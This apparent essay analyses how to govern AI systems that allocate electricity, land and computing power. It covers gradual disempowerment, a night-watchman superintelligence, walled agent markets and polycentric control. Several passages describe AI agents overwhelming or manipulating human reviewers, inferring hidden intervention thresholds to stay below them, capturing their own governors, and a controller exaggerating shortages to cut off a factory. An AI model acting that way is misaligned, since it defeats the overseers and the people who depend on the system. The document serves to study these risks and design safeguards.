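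At a tax of $150 on the fumes from each tonne of aluminium, the smelter saves $15 a tonne if somebody persuades the staff to lower their estimate of the harm by a tenth. That is $3 million a year on 200,000 tonnes, with no change to any of the four numbers. Parson would require Max to explain its decisions and would let people harmed by them appeal. But if 300,000 neighbours share the loss, each loses $10 a year, and few will think that worth an appeal.

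## How much power the centre needs, and how to limit it

Doing without a central controller would remove the risk of someone capturing it, but AI systems would still be dividing up electricity, land, money and computing power on behalf of thousands of owners, and somebody might have to restrain them. How much authority that takes depends on how fast the harm arrives and whether people can undo it.

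### What could go wrong without a centre

Suppose half of an economy's capital belongs to firms that keep people in charge of important decisions and grow by 5 per cent a year. The other half belongs to firms that hand every decision to AI and grow by 15 per cent. After twenty years the cautious firms have grown to 2.7 times their original size, but their share of capital has fallen from a half to 14 per cent. This competition becomes catastrophic if the careless firms run systems that can do irreparable damage, or if they outbid the cautious ones for land and electricity that everyone needs. It is uncertain whether carelessness would give firms such a large advantage in growth. An AI that makes expensive mistakes slows its owner's growth, and customers, insurers and courts already punish some recklessness.

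Firms in a race also have little reason to consider the harm they do to others. A tax can correct this when the harm builds up gradually, as it does with fumes, but it cannot deter an act that might kill millions, because nobody could pay for the damage afterwards. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay by an AI alignment researcher, warns that if many people have access to powerful AI, small groups could commit major acts of bioterrorism. If 10,000 groups had the means, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 10 per cent a year. Nobody knows the real figures. A group would need materials and equipment as well as instructions, and AI would also help the people who detect and treat disease.

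Markets can fail suddenly too. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, and automated trading made the fall worse. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, treat the crash as a warning, because they expect personal AI assistants to negotiate with one another just as quickly. But share prices recovered most of the loss that afternoon, and exchanges cancelled some of the most extreme trades. A crash among AI agents would be catastrophic only if it cut off something people cannot go without, for example if the agents that buy power for hospitals all stopped trading at once. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has the tools to predict, measure or monitor sudden changes in how large groups of agents behave. The company and its partners offered up to $10 million for research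 on the problem, about 0.001 per cent of the industry's annual spending on AI facilities.

### Losing influence without a coup

The slowest of these dangers can arise without an accident or malicious intent. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they have depended on people to run. People have some explicit control through votes and purchases, and some implicit control because institutions need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and artists.

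On this account, companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and income shifts from workers to companies. The companies spend some of it on shaping laws and public opinion in favour of more replacement. A state funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens, so they find it harder to reverse these changes. Anyone who holds back falls behind competitors. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an earlier stage, in which people working with AI assistants outcompete people working alone, even if using the assistants shifts the work away from what people value.

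Drago and Laine feared that rulers would stop needing the public, and Kulveit and colleagues think even the rulers might eventually lose control. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, people could remain numerous and well off while this happened, and their disempowerment would be permanent only if they also lost every realistic way to restore their influence. For example, a city that lets AI run its buses gives up nothing important as long as it can change the AI's instructions.

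*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes that everyone would lose power. People would stop earning wages, but those who own capital would collect the income that AI produces. Governments could tax any money that AI systems earned at more than 50%. If developers had solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend, the leaders of the top countries and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers. Those leaders would also be few enough to strike a deal. The essay therefore predicts that power will end up with a small elite, unless the AI is misaligned. Its rough guess is that aligned AI disempowering all humans is about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes.

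This is a good argument against the most extreme version of the scenario, but it gives little reassurance to the many people who own almost no capital. Giving everyone a loyal AI representative would help them somewhat. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit replies that companies and states would have representatives too, and better ones. Today a person can sometimes outwit a corporation because the corporation also relies on human brains. A cheap personal assistant would probably lose to the best model a corporation could rent, and a corporation's many AIs would coordinate more easily than a million assistants with different owners. The essay concludes that people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

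Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenarios contain feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Past technologies provoked resistance, and people decided which of them to adopt. That makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. Jedlička expects that conflict over AI could itself be among the worst disruptions. Timing also matters, because resistance works better while employers and governments still need the people who resist. *Position* (2026) proposes that governments tax AI by the token, and that they pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

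A crash requires someone who can pause trading, and a harm that builds up over time requires someone who can measure and tax it. Minimum standards can slow a race. Only the threat of an irreversible attack requires the power to stop people before they act, which is far more intrusive. Gradual disempowerment is a poor reason to strengthen the centre unless citizens control it, because otherwise the centre would be another institution that could function without them.

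### The night-watchman

The philosopher Robert Nozick popularised the idea of a night-watchman state, which only protects people from violence and theft. An alignment researcher's essay applies the idea to an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human. The United States and China might build one together under a treaty instead of racing each other. The ASI would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the ASI would first warn that the attack would fail and, if that did not work, destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. Countries would keep their own laws, police and economies.

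The watchman would not allocate steel or electricity, but it would have to supervise the use of computing power, because a rival superintelligence could defeat it. It would block or audit any training run that might produce one. It would also keep improving itself so that it could safely permit stronger systems and avoid holding AI back forever.

People probably could not keep such a system to a narrow task. Even with few duties, a system able to stop every army could also dictate to every parliament. The essay already extends those duties to blocking early claims to outer space, AI-enforced dictatorship and extortion in negotiations. Commenters asked what the watchman would do if China sent police to Taiwan to make arrests, or if a government massacred its own people. The essay proposes that countries settle foreseeable cases in the treaty and leave the rest to a court-like panel. It also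 suggests dividing the watchman into separate systems for choosing an action, checking that it is within the rules and carrying it out. These safeguards are reasonable for an aligned system, which the essay assumes developers know how to build. If that assumption is wrong, the panel has no means of enforcing its rulings.

Surveillance is a further difficulty, because satellites can detect an army gathering, but finding a bioweapon means looking inside laboratories. Suppose the watchman monitors a million laboratories, ten of which are making weapons. If it catches nearly all ten and wrongly suspects only one innocent laboratory in a thousand, it will still raise about 1,000 false alarms, so 99 per cent of its suspects will be innocent. It should therefore inspect before it destroys anything. One commenter noted that an AI inspector, unlike a human one, could erase everything it saw except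 its report on the banned weapons. Another replied that once such searches exist, governments will be tempted to use them for other purposes. Outsiders would need some way to verify that the inspector had erased the rest.

### A watchman on every spacecraft

*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from the research group Forethought, considers a case where a single distant centre could not work. If settlers in one galaxy attacked another, the news might take millions of years to reach the neighbours. The paper suggests that every spacecraft sent to settle another star should carry its own superintelligent watchman, which would stay more powerful than anything the settlers built. A central body would write a short common code against seizing other people's resources, destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale, and each watchman would enforce it without waiting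 for a signal. Settlers would otherwise govern themselves.

If every watchman had the same design, one bug could affect all the settlements. But each extra design makes it more likely that at least one is flawed, as with an army that uses several suppliers. Variety is safer when the damage from a failure stays local, but more dangerous when a single failure could destroy everything. Forethought gives the example of a vacuum collapse, which would spread at the speed of light but may not be physically possible.

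Forethought also worries about making a bad code permanent. It proposes reflecting for a long time before launching anything and letting legitimate authorities update the code. The watchmen might switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, although nobody would then prevent mass suffering within a galaxy. Forethought says no government should have this power of surveillance today, and it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the watchmen would enforce only the narrow code. Nobody can give such guarantees yet, so Forethought's own condition rules out building the watchmen now.

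### Markets with walls

*Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes putting the limits around a market instead of above the world's governments. AI agents would trade with one another in a "sandbox", a set of digital markets partly sealed off from the human economy. A completely sealed market would be useless because nothing made there could leave, while a completely open one would be today's economy with AI agents added. In a partly sealed market, agents could use their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision, so that a crash would wipe out agents' balances before it reached anyone's savings. Giving each person's agent the same amount of this currency, which the paper also considers, would prevent a rich person's agent from simply outbidding the others, though a more capable agent could still bid more cleverly.

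Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) added more safeguards in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They fear that many limited agents could together become as capable as a general AI without anyone noticing. Each agent would therefore have an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner. Before taking on risky work, it would deposit a bond, which it would lose for malicious or negligent behaviour. It would also pay for harm it did to others, for instance through a high fee for filling a shared database with near-duplicates. Circuit breakers would first slow down particular agents and pause the whole market only if necessary. Brunnermeier's doubts about halting trade apply here too.

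Bonds work best when the gain from cheating is small. If an agent could gain $1 million by cheating and had a 20 per cent chance of losing its bond, the bond would have to exceed $5 million to deter it. Many honest small firms could not afford that. Insurance could cover some of them, but the insurer would need a reliable way to tell careful agents from careless ones.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues call their central difficulty the leakage problem. The market is valuable only because it affects the outside world, but every channel to the outside is also a route for harm. They want people to approve consequential actions, but admit that agents could overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. If agents took a billion such actions a day and software referred one in 10,000 to people, there would be 100,000 cases to review daily. That would take 5,000 reviewers, each handling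 twenty cases a day. They propose using several layers of defence and starting with narrow pilots, such as a university campus's energy grid or the water supply of one farming district. Pilots would reveal many ordinary faults but could miss failures that appear only in very large groups of agents. Extra layers of defence also add little if they all rely on the same model.

The same researchers recommend hiding the thresholds that trigger an intervention, so that agents cannot stay just below them. But Brunnermeier expects capable AI to infer hidden rules from an authority's behaviour. Secret thresholds also make it hard for the owner of a suspended agent to argue that the suspension was a mistake.

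Identity rules also raise the question of what AI agents may own. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes giving agents a legal identity and liability through companies called A-corps. To the objection that AIs might then come to control much of the economy, it replies that people would still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That reply is weak if Kulveit and colleagues are right that voters lose influence once states can do without them.

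This market design still has a centre, because somebody must keep the register of identities, watch for trouble and be able to stop the market. Tomašev and colleagues accept that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture these systems and disable them or turn them against others. They call for accountable governors but leave open how to keep them accountable.

### Many centres

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied people who had solved a similar problem on a small scale. Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* describes communities that managed shared pastures, fisheries and water for generations without handing control to the state or dividing everything into private property. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed each villager to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the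 winter. The official who enforced it kept half of the fines. Near Valencia in Spain, farmers take disputes over irrigation water to a weekly court whose judges are also farmers.

In the arrangements that lasted, users generally had a say in the rules, watched one another and punished first offences lightly. In larger systems, local groups were nested inside bigger ones. Ostrom and her colleagues called this kind of government polycentric. A polycentric electricity system might have an AI controller for each region, a joint body that managed only the lines between regions, and courts and inspectors that answered to neither. If a regional controller failed or fell into the wrong hands, neighbouring regions could notice and take over some of its work.

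Villagers who have known each other all their lives are very different from millions of software agents that can copy themselves or change their names. Permanent identities and bonds would restore some of the conditions that made cooperation work in the villages Ostrom studied. She also studied larger groups, including California groundwater basins with hundreds of users, among them cities and large companies. The harder problem is that overlapping authorities move slowly and each can leave a danger for the others to deal with, when one lax region is enough to allow irreversible harm. Polycentric government would therefore still need a common ban on the worst weapons and inspectors with access everywhere, which is a small part of what the night-watchman would do.

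| Design | What the centre may do | What stays local | How people stop it | What continues without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night-watchman | Prevent war, mass killing and rival superintelligences | Laws, policing, ordinary economic life | Consensus of the major powers | Governments and markets, without its protection |
| Watchman on every spacecraft | Set a short universal code | Everything the code does not forbid | Votes to update the code; possibly a planned switch-off | Each settlement's own government |
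| Walled agent market | Register, tax, suspend and halt agents | Trades and prices | Regulators and courts, if nobody has captured them | The human economy outside |
| Polycentric government | Handle shared problems and set minimum rules | Most allocation and enforcement | Other centres, courts and voters | The remaining centres |

### Limits on a controller

A controller that allocates resources needs limits. For example, it could exaggerate a power shortage on a winter evening as an excuse to cut off a particular factory. It could not do this undetected if a separate body owned the meters and published their readings, and an auditor compared the readings with the controller's orders. Dividing the work could slow urgent decisions, and it achieves little if all three bodies use the same AI model. But the audit can usually happen after the decision, and reading a meter does not require AI.

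Another way to limit a controller is to make its authority expire unless it is renewed. Under the night-watchman proposal, all the major powers must agree before anyone can retire the watchman. Suppose there are five powers, deciding independently, and the watchman has become harmful enough that each has an 80 per cent chance of wanting it gone. All five would agree only a third of the time. If the watchman's authority lapsed unless at least three powers renewed it, the harmful watchman would lose the vote 94 per cent of the time. A good watchman would win 94 per cent of the time if each power had an 80 per cent chance of supporting it, but would have only a 55 per cent chance of winning ten votes in a row. A lapse should therefore reduce a controller's powers in steps, and the last safe plan should stay in force while people decide what to do.

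An expiry date on an AI controller's authority does little to limit it if nobody can manage without the controller. The US Congress put a time limit on a foreign surveillance power, Section 702, in 2008 and had renewed it three times by 2024. Each renewal still gave Congress a useful chance to change the rules. A refusal to renew the controller's authority would be more believable if regions regularly practised running without it. For example, each region could do so for one day a year, when electricity was plentiful.

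Local reserves give people time to refuse, but they are expensive. Suppose each of ten regions has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing a 100-megawatt generator on a given evening. Covering every region separately would take 1,000 megawatts of reserves, while a shared reserve of 300 would be enough on about 99 evenings in 100. The shared reserve is much cheaper, but whoever controls it decides who gets help. As a compromise, each region could keep 20 megawatts for its hospitals, water pumps and telephones, and share the rest.

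An owner whose factory loses power too often should be able to appeal. In the earlier example, an official had a political donor's factory cut off on seven evenings out of twenty, too few for the owner to prove bias. At the same rate, five winters would bring 35 cuts in 100 evenings. If cuts were random, the chance of any of the six factories losing power that often would be less than one in a thousand. An appeals body that keeps records for years can therefore detect bias that a single complaint could not prove. It could also rerun the controller's decisions with the owner's political donations removed from the data, a test that nobody can run on a human official. Appeals come too late to save a batch of bread, so the baker would also need compensation.

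Leaving is quicker than appealing, at least for a smelter that can build its own power station. But if the users with the best alternatives leave, those who remain have to pay for the shared power lines, and more of them may want to leave too. A leaving fee that covers those costs would slow the departures. No one can have a right to leave a ban on bioweapons, however. One commenter on the night-watchman proposal suggested having several watchmen with separate territories and free movement between them, but a dangerous laboratory could then move to the most permissive territory.

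Several controllers can instead watch one another. Under the proposal, if the United States and China could not agree on a single watchman, a Chinese one might oversee America and its allies while an American one oversaw the rest of the world. They could deadlock over a case like Taiwan, a problem the essay leaves unsolved. Part of the answer is to require one watchman's approval for some actions and both for others. Suppose each watchman misses 5 per cent of real threats and wrongly suspects 1 per cent of harmless activities, with independent errors. If either can act alone, together they miss only 0.25 per cent of threats but wrongly interfere with about 2 per cent of harmless activities. If both must agree, they wrongly interfere with only one harmless activity in 10,000 but miss almost 10 per cent of threats. Either watchman could therefore be allowed to pause a suspicious project for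 a few days, but both would have to agree to destroy it.

Competition law can keep several controllers in existence. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends taxing excessive accumulations of computing power and flagging any owner or group of agents that seeks too much of it. Breaking up a controller loses some of the gains from coordination, and ten companies that rent the same model may behave much like one. Court cases take years, while agents could take over a market in days, so limits that are announced in advance and that software can check continuously would work faster. Open technical standards, which *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends, would let customers switch suppliers before a court had ruled. But competition law can do little to restrain a government that runs the controller itself, unless independent courts can order that government to let others offer the same service.
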